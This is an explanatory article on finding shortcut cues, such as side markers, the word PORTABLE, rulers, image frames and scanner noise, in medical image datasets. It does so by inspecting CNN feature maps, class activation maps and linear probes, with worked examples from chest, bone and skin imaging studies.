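# Using Feature-Map Activations to Detect Shortcut Cues Such as Text Tags and Markers in Image Datasets

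## Shortcut cues in medical images and what a feature map records

A shortcut cue is a feature of an image that predicts the label in the collected data but has no bearing on the clinical question. The most obvious cues in medical images are things people added, such as a metal letter marking the patient's left side, the word PORTABLE, or a ruler beside a mole. A convolutional neural network (CNN), an image classifier that learns from labelled examples, can pick up such a cue as readily as diseased tissue, because training rewards whatever predicts the label. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) list spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour as other names for the problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

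One way to look for shortcut cues is to inspect a network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that each layer computes from an image. A marker in the corner of a radiograph usually produces a patch of high values at the corresponding position in some of these grids. How much one can conclude from this patch depends on where the cue came from and how the network computes the grid.

### How a marker comes to predict a disease

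Most cues have a good clinical reason to exist. Human anatomy is nearly symmetrical, and a few people have mirrored organs, so a radiograph alone does not reliably show which side is which. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* describes a premature baby with a collapsed lung who died after doctors, working from a radiograph with no side marker, opened the wrong side of the chest. Technicians therefore place an L or R in the field of view, often with their own initials. The letter is unrelated to disease, but hospitals use different markers and each technician works on particular machines, so the marker can identify where an image was taken.

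The word PORTABLE has a more direct link to illness. A technician brings the X-ray machine to the bedside when a patient is too sick to go to it, and patients that sick are more likely to have pneumonia or an enlarged heart. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of shortcuts in medical image questions, lists portable markers and projection labels (AP and PA, for the direction the beam crosses the chest) as cues to severity and inpatient status.

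In dermatology images, the shortcut cue often reflects a doctor's suspicion, because clinicians circle worrying lesions in ink and place rulers beside the ones they want to measure. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports that in ISIC2019, a public collection of skin-lesion images, rulers and skin marks appear beside malignant lesions, while colourful plasters appear near benign ones.

The annotations on an ultrasound image can almost give away which view it shows. Once the right view appears, a sonographer freezes the frame and adds text and calipers, the small crosses that mark the ends of a measurement. In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a network on annotated frames to recognise the standard views of head, abdomen and femur. It reached 97.0% accuracy on annotated test images and 85.6% on images without annotations.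 Some of that gap is due to image quality, since sonographers annotate their best frames. Head views with annotations averaged 3.76 out of 10 for quality, against 2.92 for those without. But quality cannot explain most of the gap, because accuracy on the unannotated test images rose to as much as 93.8% when the researchers erased the annotations from the training images.

Signs of treatment can also be shortcut cues. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so the tube appears mostly in images of patients who have already been diagnosed. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte et al., 2022) reports an AUC of 0.85 when the positive test images had drains and 0.77 when they did not. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative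 one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Black borders, timestamps and device names come from the machine or the software that exports the image. They can identify the scanner or the period of collection, and hospitals do not assign patients to scanners at random. *CAMEO* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing skin conditions, cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion was removed from the image. The classifiers were probably relying on rulers, ink, hair and frame borders.

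Shortcut cues are not rare in medical images. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) describes the hand-labelling of 22,012 mammograms, which found circular skin markers in 4,905 images and triangular ones in 1,186. The dataset had no record of either type of marker. It did have a tag for images taken with special compression equipment, but that tag missed many cases.

All these cues are localised, meaning that each occupies a small region that could be cropped out. Others are diffuse. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, make roughly this distinction in their taxonomy, separating tags and hospital devices from noise, blur and acquisition settings. Diffuse cues can be very informative. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, a network identified the scanner model from a hip radiograph with an AUC of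 1.00. Both kinds can also occur in the same image. In PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest radiographs, one manufacturer's images carry an "R" marker as well as any noise pattern the machine produces. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, could not tell from their curves which of the two was responsible.

### Pooled hospitals and the word PORTABLE

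Pooling images from several hospitals can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one of them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% of which were labeled with pneumonia, with radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of which were. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

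A CNN trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. It scored much lower within each source (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH), and it scored 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana. A second CNN, trained only to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps showed heavy weight on the metal side tokens, but the tokens were mostly unnecessary because, on average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

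The same thing happened within Mount Sinai. Inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with inverted colours and distinctive text indicating side and portable use. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%). A CNN correctly identified the department for every test image, and the researchers noticed the text only when they later inspected the images by hand.

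Those heatmaps come from the model that identifies the hospital. Zech's blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, shows heatmaps for pneumonia itself. One NIH radiograph received a predicted pneumonia risk of 2.4%, which is twice the base rate and higher than the prediction for about 88% of the dataset. Its heatmap showed a large negative weight on the patch in the upper right lung that looked like pneumonia, and positive weight on the word PORTABLE, the side markers and the edges of the frame.

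It is easy to read too much into this heatmap. The NIH data do not record which scans were portable, so Zech could not check how strongly the word PORTABLE correlates with pneumonia. The heatmap also does not show what the model would have predicted with the word painted over. A model that relied on the word might well pass a test at a new hospital, because bedside scans are associated with severe illness nearly everywhere.

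### From pixels to a feature map

To a CNN a greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For a 3 by 3 filter with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ (the bias), the sum at row $i$ and column $j$ of image $x$ is

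$$z_{i,j} = b + \sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_{u,v}\,x_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

Most CNNs then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting grid is the feature map, and each number in it is an activation. A learned filter and its output together form a channel, and a layer has dozens or hundreds of channels. Each filter in a later layer has weights for all the channels of the layer before, so later layers can combine edges into corners and corners into letter-like shapes.

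Take an invented filter whose three rows are all (−1, 0, 1), with a bias of zero. It subtracts the left column from the right and so responds to vertical edges where the image turns brighter from left to right. Place it on the left edge of a white letter stroke, with brightness 0.95 against a background of 0.10:

$$3 \times (0.95 - 0.10) = 2.55$$

Now place it on a faint bone edge, where brightness goes from 0.40 to 0.50:

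$$3 \times (0.50 - 0.40) = 0.30$$

The letter produces an activation eight and a half times as large as the bone's. At the stroke's right edge, where white changes to black, the sum is −2.55, which the ReLU sets to zero. This channel therefore detects only the left edges of letters, and a different channel has to detect the right edges. With a bias of −0.50, the letter's activation is still 2.05, but the bone edge falls below zero and no longer appears in the map.

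Image borders need separate care because many CNNs surround the image with a ring of zeros, called padding, to keep the output the same size as the input. Where tissue of brightness 0.40 reaches the left border, the same filter computes 3 × (0.40 − 0) = 1.20, four times its value at the bone edge, even though the image has no edge there. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* that padding can itself become a shortcut. They trained a network to outline skin lesions using a dataset where the lesions sit near the centre of the picture. The network had trouble with lesions near the border, most likely because the pixels affected by padding had almost always been background during training. Training on off-centre crops fixed the problem.

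Feature maps get smaller deeper in the network. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, and a stride of 2 halves the map's height and width. Pooling also shrinks the map, by summarising small blocks. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block, so if the letter's 2.55 and the bone's 0.30 fall in the same block, it keeps 2.55 and discards 0.30. Average pooling would take the mean of the block, so both values would contribute.

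Activations in deeper layers depend on more of the image. An activation's receptive field is the area of input pixels that can affect it. After one 3 by 3 convolution, that area is 3 pixels wide. A 2 by 2 pooling step with stride 2 widens it to 4, and a second 3 by 3 convolution widens it to 8, because neighbouring cells on the halved grid are two input pixels apart. In the network of Zech and colleagues, an input of 224 by 224 pixels ends as a 7 by 7 grid, with cells 32 pixels apart and receptive fields much wider than that. A bright cell in the last layer therefore marks an approximate area, and the bright patch can extend well beyond the marker that caused it.

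### Encoded or used, activated or relevant

White text on a dark background has about the highest contrast a radiograph can contain, and the edge filters a network needs to analyze bones or lungs also respond to letters. Text therefore strongly activates the early feature maps of almost any CNN, including one whose prediction would be the same without the text.

A cue is *encoded* if it can be read from the activations, and *used* if changing it changes the prediction. A network can hardly use a cue without encoding it, but it can encode many things that have no effect on its predictions.

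An experiment by Zech and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of a correlation between hospital and diagnosis. They assembled cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the trained model scored an AUC of 0.739 on images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The tokens and scanners were the same in both cohorts, so the hospital was presumably just as easy to identify from the pixels, but it helped predict pneumonia only when the rates differed. The rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is stronger evidence than the drop in Indiana, where the test set contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the scores have wide margins of error. The experiment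 doesn't show how much hospital information the balanced model still encoded. Measuring that would require examining the model's layers.

The usual tool for testing whether a layer encodes a cue is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that layer's activations while the network stays frozen. The probes of Pedersen and colleagues average each channel's map into one number and feed those numbers to a single linear layer. Their probes predict disease, but a probe can also learn to predict whether an image contains a side marker. If it succeeds on new images, the layer encodes the marker. A concept activation vector (CAV) expresses the same idea as a direction in the layer's activation space along which images with the cue differ from images without it. Neither tool shows whether the network uses the cue, since the probe is a separate classifier and the network's later layers may not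 use the activations it relies on.

A channel's activation is how strongly it responds, while its relevance is how much that response contributed to a given output. Many CNNs score a diagnosis by averaging each last-layer feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. Suppose one channel responds to text with an average of 2.0 and has a weight of 0.05, while another responds to hazy lung with an average of 0.3 and has a weight of 2.0. The text channel adds 0.10 to the score and the lung channel adds 0.60, even though the text channel's average activation is much higher. Class activation maps, the heatmaps used in Zech's pictures, apply such weights at each position in the feature maps.

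Even a weighted heatmap can be ambiguous. *CAMEO* uses Grad-CAM++, which takes its weights from gradients, and its heatmaps repeatedly highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner of images from a common skin-lesion dataset. The paper attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges, and blanks out that corner of the heatmap. That explanation may be right, but a classifier that relied on the ruler could produce the same heatmap, and blanking the corner would not stop the classifier from relying on it.

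It is just as easy to make the opposite error and trust a map because nothing in it stands out. Juodelyte and colleagues trained networks to find lung masses in CT slices after adding a small letter tag to some of the positive images, then tested them with the tag on the negatives instead. As the share of tagged positives in training rose, the AUC of a network pretrained on everyday photographs fell from 0.84 to 0.02. At 0.02, the network ranked nearly every healthy slice above nearly every diseased one. When they repeated the test with a smoothing filter too weak to see, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01, so the filter reversed the ranking as completely as the tag had. Such a filter doesn't stand out at any one place in a feature map, because at most it lowers the edge responses slightly everywhere.

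## Reading one image's feature maps from the first layer to the last

To find a cue that sits in one place, such as a text tag, analysts usually follow a single image through the network and note which feature maps at each layer are bright where the tag is. They choose a few layers, record the activations, rank the channels, plot the strongest ones, enlarge the plots to the size of the image, and place them beside a class activation map. These steps are simple, but nearly every one involves a choice that can make the same tag look dominant or disappear.

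DenseNet-169, a CNN with 169 layers, is a convenient network to work through. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, built the DenseNet family from blocks in which every layer receives the maps of all the layers before it. In DenseNet-169 the first convolution and the first pooling step each halve the grid, and so do the three transitions between its four blocks. Five halvings make a total stride of 32, so an image 320 pixels wide ends as a grid 10 cells wide. Each layer inside a block adds 32 new maps, and each transition halves the number of maps, which gives these sizes:

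| Where | Grid | Channels | Input pixels per cell side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 160 × 160 | 64 | 2 |
| End of block 1 | 80 × 80 | 256 | 4 |
| End of block 2 | 40 × 40 | 512 | 8 |
| End of block 3 | 20 × 20 | 1,280 | 16 |
| End of block 4 | 10 × 10 | 1,664 | 32 |

### Choosing layers and recording activations

The five layers in the table are also a sensible choice. In an older network that is a simple chain, any layer would do, because all the information has to pass through every layer, as *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) points out. In a DenseNet, information about a tag can bypass a layer in the middle of a block, and all the information comes together again only at the block's end.

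The same design limits how precisely one can date a cue. A block passes its earlier maps on unchanged, so a map that is bright on the tag at the end of block 1 may come from the block's very first layer. The transitions are different, because each one mixes all the incoming channels into new ones. A tag that is still visible at the end of block 4 has therefore survived three rounds of mixing. (For finding the depth at which a cue first becomes readable, a linear probe at each layer is a better tool than the eye.)

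Recording the activations takes a few lines of code. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, in *Deep Learning with Python*, builds a second model with the same input as the original and the chosen layers as its outputs, so one pass of the image returns all the maps. The image needs the same preprocessing as the training images, or the maps will show the network's response to a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

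It also matters whether one records activations before or after the ReLU. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025), a tool for browsing activations, records them before the ReLU and then takes absolute values. With the edge filter from the earlier example, this would count the right edge of a white letter as strongly as the left, although later layers never receive the right edge from that channel. This is harmless for describing what a filter matches. For tracing a shortcut cue, the values after the ReLU are better, since a cue can only affect the prediction through the values that later layers receive.

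Some bright lines in a feature map come from zero padding rather than the image. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed an all-zero input into a traffic-light detector and averaged the maps of each layer. The first layer's average was flat. In the second, a rim one cell wide appeared along the border, and it thickened in the following layers until lines began to spread inwards.

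On a radiograph, a reader could easily mistake such a rim for the network's response to an image frame. The rim may also be asymmetrical, because at the common input size of 224 pixels, several standard networks effectively apply some of their padding only at the top and left. A simple precaution is to run an all-zero input through the same layers first and compare the maps, because whatever appears in the all-zero maps cannot have come from the radiograph. These artefacts can also affect the output. The detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of 7% when the light fell in the affected band, and a high score when Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the scene up or down.

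### Ranking the channels

Each layer has hundreds of maps, so most people plot only the most activated ones. Ranking them requires reducing each map to a single number, and the method used to compute that number matters a lot for small cues.

In an invented example, two maps at the end of block 1 each have 80 × 80 = 6,400 cells. The text map has an activation of 3.0 in the 40 cells covering a tag and zero everywhere else. The bone map has an activation of 0.2 in 3,000 cells. The L2 norm in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared activations.

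| Ranking by | Text map | Bone map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.019 | 0.094 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| L2 norm | 19.0 | 11.0 |

The bone map's mean activation is five times the text map's, so if the layer has a few dozen maps like the bone map, a plot of the top maps by mean will leave out the text map. Ranking by the maximum or the norm puts the text map first. However, a single bright cell at a padded corner can put a map at the top of a ranking by maximum.

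Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues compared several of these summaries and found that the mean, the norm and a sum over the cells above an automatic threshold worked about equally well. This result probably doesn't carry over to tags and letters a few millimetres high, because the researchers were separating classes such as sharks and cats, and a shark fills much more of the picture than a side marker does.

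The length of the list also matters, because sixteen maps are a quarter of the channels in DenseNet-169's first convolution but less than 1% of those at the end of block 4. This low coverage is somewhat less of a problem than it seems, because deep layers are sparse. In *Visualizing Salient Network Activations in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rajaraman and Antani trained a network to classify medical images by type and plotted its maps for a CT and an MRI image. In the first layer, almost every channel was active and the maps kept nearly all the detail of the image. In the deep layers, many maps were blank.

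There is little need to rank the maps. The maps get smaller as the number of channels grows, so all 1,664 from the end of block 4 fit into a mosaic of 41 by 41 tiles, only about 410 pixels wide. Yosinski and colleagues built a viewer that tiles all 256 maps of a layer into one picture and updates it live as someone moves objects in front of a webcam.

Their viewer also shows why one image is not enough to name a channel. One channel responded most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to the flowers on a blanket. Similarly, a channel that is bright on the word PORTABLE in one radiograph may also respond to screws, wires and anything else with sharp white edges.

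### Scaling and enlarging the maps

A plotting program has to convert activations into colours, and the simplest way is to scale each map separately. The code in Deep Learning with Python subtracts each map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and rescales the result to the range from 0 to 255. This helps reveal faint patterns, but a map would look the same if all its values were a hundred times smaller, so readers can't tell from the plot whether the text or the bone produced the larger response.

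The alternative is a common scale for the layer. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues take the lowest and highest activations over all channels and images in a layer, $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$, and scale every value $A$ as

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}$$

A common scale makes the strengths comparable, but one white letter can set its maximum. With the letter at 2.55 and the bone edge at 0.30, as in the earlier example, the bone edge reaches only 12% of the range and is barely visible. An analyst who saw only this plot might think the network ignores bone. It seems best to make both plots, using separate scales to check whether a cue is present and the common scale to judge its strength. Neither plot allows comparisons between layers, because a 2.0 in block 1 and a 2.0 in block 4 are sums over different inputs with different weights.

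The last layer's 10 by 10 grid covers a 320-pixel image, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Plotting programs usually enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells into smooth blobs. The blending produces all of a blob's detail, including its seemingly precise outline and centre. A text tag 40 pixels wide and 15 high covers parts of two or three cells. If a screw ends 20 pixels from the tag, the two may share a cell, and smoothing can't separate them. Enlarging the grid without blending looks cruder but shows the map's true resolution, because the cells stay visible.

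### Class activation maps

The plots so far show activation, not relevance. A class activation map (CAM) brings in relevance by multiplying each of the last layer's maps by the weight its channel has in the class score, then adding them up:

$$M(x,y) = \sum_k w_k A_k(x,y)$$

Here $A_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at one cell of the grid and $w_k$ is that channel's weight. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised the method for networks whose score is a weighted sum of the maps' averages. For a grid of $Z$ cells and a bias $b$, the score of such a network is

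$$S = b + \sum_k w_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y) = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M(x,y)$$

The second form only changes the order of the additions, but it shows that the score, apart from the bias, is exactly the average of the CAM over its cells. The equation does not trace the score back to pixels. With receptive fields this wide, a high CAM value over a tag may partly depend on bone some distance away.

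Many networks have further layers between the last feature maps and the score, which leaves no single weight per channel. For these, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use gradients. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages it over the grid to get a weight for the channel:

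$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(x,y)}$$

In a network like DenseNet-169, every one of these gradients equals $w_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM produces the same pattern as CAM. In other networks, the weights are accurate only for small changes. Deleting a tag is usually a large change, so the gradient may predict its effect poorly.

Grad-CAM also ends with a ReLU, which removes all negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only what supports the chosen class. This works well for locating a cat in a photograph, but it can hide shortcut cues that lower the class's score. If a network learned that colourful plasters go with benign lesions, a plaster would lower its score for malignancy, and the rectified map for malignancy would be blank at that spot. Plotting the values before the ReLU avoids the problem, as does making a second map for the benign class.

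The coarse grid is harder to fix. Computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer gives finer cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps there are less specific to the class. Zhou and colleagues instead removed late layers from GoogLeNet, an image classifier, to raise its final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, and then retrained it. The share of test photographs in which it failed to locate the object (allowing five guesses) fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but its classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. The drawback for an audit is that it would examine the retrained network instead of the original.

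Scaling is also a problem in these maps. *Deep Learning with Python* divides the heatmap by its own maximum, so the hottest spot is equally red whether the predicted probability of the class is high or close to zero. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), which presents a system for finding fractures and writing reports, avoids this by tying the overlay's opacity to the predicted probability of a fracture and hiding the overlay when that probability is below 0.50. This suits a radiologist looking for fractures, but it hides the overlay from someone looking for shortcut cues in every image where a cue may have pushed the probability below 0.50. For its illustrations, the same paper puts the maps of all the views in an examination on one shared scale, so a reader can compare them.

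### Screws, text and a frame in bone radiographs

In 2019, researchers applied the whole procedure to MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 radiographs of the arm and hand that radiologists had labelled normal or abnormal. They trained DenseNet-169 on images scaled to 320 by 320 pixels. At the end of each stage of the network, they plotted the 16 most activated maps in blue, white and red, with blue for values near zero, and overlaid a class activation map (CAM) on the radiograph.

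The researchers trained four versions. Three started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One of these was then trained on all body parts, one on wrists only and one on fingers only. The fourth version started from random weights and was trained on wrists. All four reached roughly 80% accuracy.

The procedure worked as hoped on an image of a fractured wrist. The first convolution separated the limb from the background, the maps showed the wrist's outline by the end of block 2, and most of the final maps were bright near the fracture.

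For an image of a wrist with metal screws, the version of the network trained on wrists produced maps that were bright on both the screws and the text before the end of block 1. Blocks 3 and 4 partly separated the two, and many of the final maps showed only the screws. But the text was still stronger than the screws in the CAM. The researchers argued that the prediction should count as a misclassification because the network had based it on the wrong feature.

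It may seem odd that text can dominate the CAM when most of the maps show screws, but a CAM adds up weighted activations and does not count maps. Suppose three channels respond to the screws, each with an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.2, and a single channel responds to the text with an activation of 3.0 and a weight of 0.6. Where the screws are, the CAM has the value

$$3 \times (2.0 \times 0.2) = 1.2$$

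and where the text is, it has

$$3.0 \times 0.6 = 1.8$$

The one text channel outweighs the three screw channels. An analyst who looked only at the top feature maps would see three that respond to the screws and one that responds to the text, and would probably conclude that the network had learned to ignore the text.

The CAM can also exaggerate a cue's importance, because the score depends on the average over all the cells, not on the brightest one. Say the screws cover eight cells of the 10 by 10 grid, the text covers two, and the rest are zero. The screws then add 8 × 1.2 / 100 = 0.096 to the score and the text adds 2 × 1.8 / 100 = 0.036. Although the text is the reddest spot, nearly three-quarters of the evidence for an abnormality comes from the screws, and the network might well give the same answer without the text. The researchers did not report such sums for the real image or rerun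 the network with the text covered, so the map alone doesn't justify their verdict of a misclassification. The text contributed to the score, but it is unknown whether it decided the prediction.

They ran other versions of the network on a wrist with screws. The one that started from random weights failed to pick out the overall shape of the wrist in its early layers, but it extracted the text as effectively as before. Networks trained on ImageNet already have text detectors. Yosinski and colleagues found some in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers of such a network, even though none of its classes is text. Evidently a network can also learn to respond to text from radiographs alone.

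The researchers attribute this to the text in most MURA images. That might explain why the network detects text, but not why text would count towards an abnormality. Text that appears in nearly every image is little help in identifying the abnormal ones, unless its wording, style or position differs between normal and abnormal images.

The version trained on all body parts had even more images with text in its training set, yet it showed the smallest text bias, and its final maps concentrated around the screws. Perhaps some feature of the text correlated with abnormality in wrists in particular, and the other body parts diluted that correlation. Or the larger training set may simply have produced better screw detectors. One image isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The maps from the finger-only version don't help, because although it picked out nails in a thumb by the end of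 block 1, a nail in a thumb is about as easy to detect as abnormalities get.

The network wrongly classified an image of a wrist with a displaced scaphoid, one of the small bones near the thumb, as normal. The CAM for this image was blue around the wrist, which made every other region look abnormal by comparison, but the network is unlikely to have found signs of disease in the empty background. If the plot scales each CAM to its own range, the highest values in the image appear red even when all of them are low. In that case, the strength of the red on the text in the screw case can't be compared with that of the red in any other image either.

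The last case involves a frame around the image instead of text. Some MURA images have this extra rectangular border, and the researchers chose one that shows a finger with a misaligned tip. The hand and fingers did not stand out in the early maps. The frame stayed visible through the whole network, and by the end of block 4 its edges made up a considerable part of the final maps. When the researchers cropped out the frame, the hand and finger stood out much better in the maps.

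This is the closest the work comes to an experiment, since it changes the image and looks at what happens. However, the appendix lists the framed image under the finger-only network and the cropped image under the one trained on all body parts, so the network seems to have changed along with the image. Cropping may also have enlarged the finger, if the researchers scaled the result back up to 320 pixels. The better maps apparently did not lead to a better diagnosis, because the researchers say the network still could not recognise the deformity, so the frame that cluttered the maps may not have caused the error.

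This is thin evidence about DenseNet-169 on bone radiographs in general. The researchers picked the cases by hand and published eight sets of maps, three of them for wrists with screws. They considered the cases representative but did not count how many of the 40,561 images have text or a frame that dominates the CAM, so a reader cannot tell whether the failures are common or rare. The networks were also fairly weak. They misclassified about one image in five, and the researchers did not try to optimise the training, so some of the odd maps may reflect poor training more than any shortcut in the data. The suspicion about the text was still reasonable, but testing it requires changing the images. Another team did this by covering the labels on MURA radiographs, and the AUC rose from 0.844, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

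## At what depth text, borders and scanner noise appear

In the bone radiographs, text already stood out in the feature maps before the end of block 1. Linear-probe measurements suggest that the early layers may still not be the best place to look for it, because small added shapes affect classification mainly in the later layers, while noise can do so from the start. The two findings are compatible because a layer can respond to the strokes of a letter long before any layer separates letters from ribs, screws and other bright edges.

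### Attaching a linear probe

A probe on a layer with $K$ channels receives the averages of the layer's $K$ feature maps, $a_1$ to $a_K$. From these it computes a probability:

$$p = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k a_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $v_k$ and the constant $c$. Training a separate probe at each layer shows how prediction of the label improves with depth.

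A probe can be trained to predict either the cue or the disease. A probe for a side marker requires images labelled for the marker, and the marker should be equally common in sick and healthy patients, or the probe can succeed by detecting disease. A probe for the disease needs no cue labels for training, but it reveals a cue only indirectly, through differences between images with and without the cue.

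A probe's success needs to be compared with a control. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) used probes to predict kidney abnormalities from the layers of a pretrained network and of one with random weights. The probes performed equally well on both networks at the shallowest stage, and better on the pretrained one only at deeper stages. Success at an early layer may therefore be weak evidence of what a network has learned, since random filters also preserve much of the image.

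A failed probe is ambiguous too. *Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) explains that the information may be absent or just hard to extract. In the kidney work, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.605, while the same network reached 0.840 when the researchers trained all its layers for the task. Probes at different depths also differ in size. In DenseNet-169, a probe has 64 weights at the first convolution and 1,664 at the end of block 4, so the deep probe can overfit badly when there are few training images.

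Even a reliable probe can't show whether a network uses the cues it encodes. *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) examined a CNN trained on synthetic brain scans with known biases. The network encoded the biases throughout its layers, but stronger encoding did not necessarily mean that it used them to classify disease.

### Confidence at each layer

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, looked for shortcuts by measuring how confident disease probes are at each depth. They define confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. Averaged over $N$ images, it is

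$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - 0.5|$$

and lies between 0 and 0.5. (Their own formula leaves out the division by $N$.) Four images with probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.50 have distances of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0, so the average confidence is about 0.24.

The measure is based on the premise that a shortcut cue is usually easier to recognise than disease. A network that relies on a cue should therefore become confident earlier, or more confident overall, than one that has to recognise the disease. Plotting $C$ against depth should show where this happens.

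The measure doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right or which class is predicted, so probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 both score 0.45. It does depend on how common the disease is in the training images. If 1% of them are positive, a probe that has learned only that proportion will predict 0.01 for every image and score 0.49, almost the maximum. Boland and colleagues avoided this problem by training on equal numbers of positive and negative images.

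### Added noise and added squares

The main experiment used pairs of ResNet-18 networks (CNNs with 18 layers), trained to detect pneumothorax on 2,914 radiographs from CheXpert, a large Stanford collection. One network in each pair learned from the original images, and the other learned from images in which a synthetic cue always appeared with the disease. The cue was faint noise over the whole image (a random value between 0 and 0.15 at each pixel), a small square in a fixed place, or one in a random place.

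The researchers then fitted the probes and tested both networks on images where the cue was equally common in both classes. With noise, predictions from the earliest layers were far more confident in the network trained on the cue than in the network trained without it. With either kind of square, a large difference appeared only in the later layers. Boland and colleagues think noise consists of low-level features that need very little processing, unlike a square.

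They show the confidence curves only as plots, but give numbers for how strongly each cue affected the final predictions. The gap in the table is the difference in sensitivity between diseased images with and without the cue.

| Cue | Gap, trained without cue | Gap, trained with cue | AUC, cue in both classes | AUC, no cue in test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.131 | 1.000 | 0.489 | 0.491 |
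| Fixed square | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.599 |
| Random square | 0.015 | 0.991 | 0.554 | 0.704 |

The AUCs are for the networks trained with the cue. A gap of 1.000 means the network detected every diseased image with the cue and none without it. All three cues almost completely determined the predictions, so shortcut strength alone doesn't explain the difference in depth.

On images without any cue (last column), the clean network scored 0.754 and the network trained with random squares scored 0.704, so the second network must have learned a fair amount about pneumothorax as well as the squares. The network trained with noise performed at chance. Perhaps the later layers learn little about the disease when a cue is available in the first layers, but three cues are too few to establish that.

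The gaps shrank when the link between cue and disease was weaker. At a prevalence of 75% instead of 100%, they were 0.445 for noise, 0.387 for the fixed square and 0.201 for the random square. The random square, the more complex cue, lost its influence fastest.

Boland and colleagues saw similar curves on ISIC 2017, a set of skin-lesion images, and with DenseNet-121, a smaller relative of DenseNet-169. When the cue was perfectly correlated, the gaps on the skin images were 1.000 for noise, 0.777 for the fixed square and 0.844 for the random square.

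The overconfidence was noticeably weaker in DenseNet-121, but it became much stronger when the validation images, which decide when training stops, contained the same correlation as the training images. People usually split off validation images at random from the same collection, so both sets share the same shortcut. The curves showing stronger overconfidence are therefore probably closer to what an auditor would find.

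In an earlier paper from the same group, *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) found that a cue's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how much the network relied on it. They measured depth using prediction depth, which is roughly the layer from which simple classifiers agree with the network's final answer.

The early overconfidence might come from the probes instead of the network, because the probes on the biased network were presumably trained on biased images too. Any set of edge filters will respond to noise, even in a network that never saw noise during training. Fitting probes to the clean network with the biased images would separate the two explanations.

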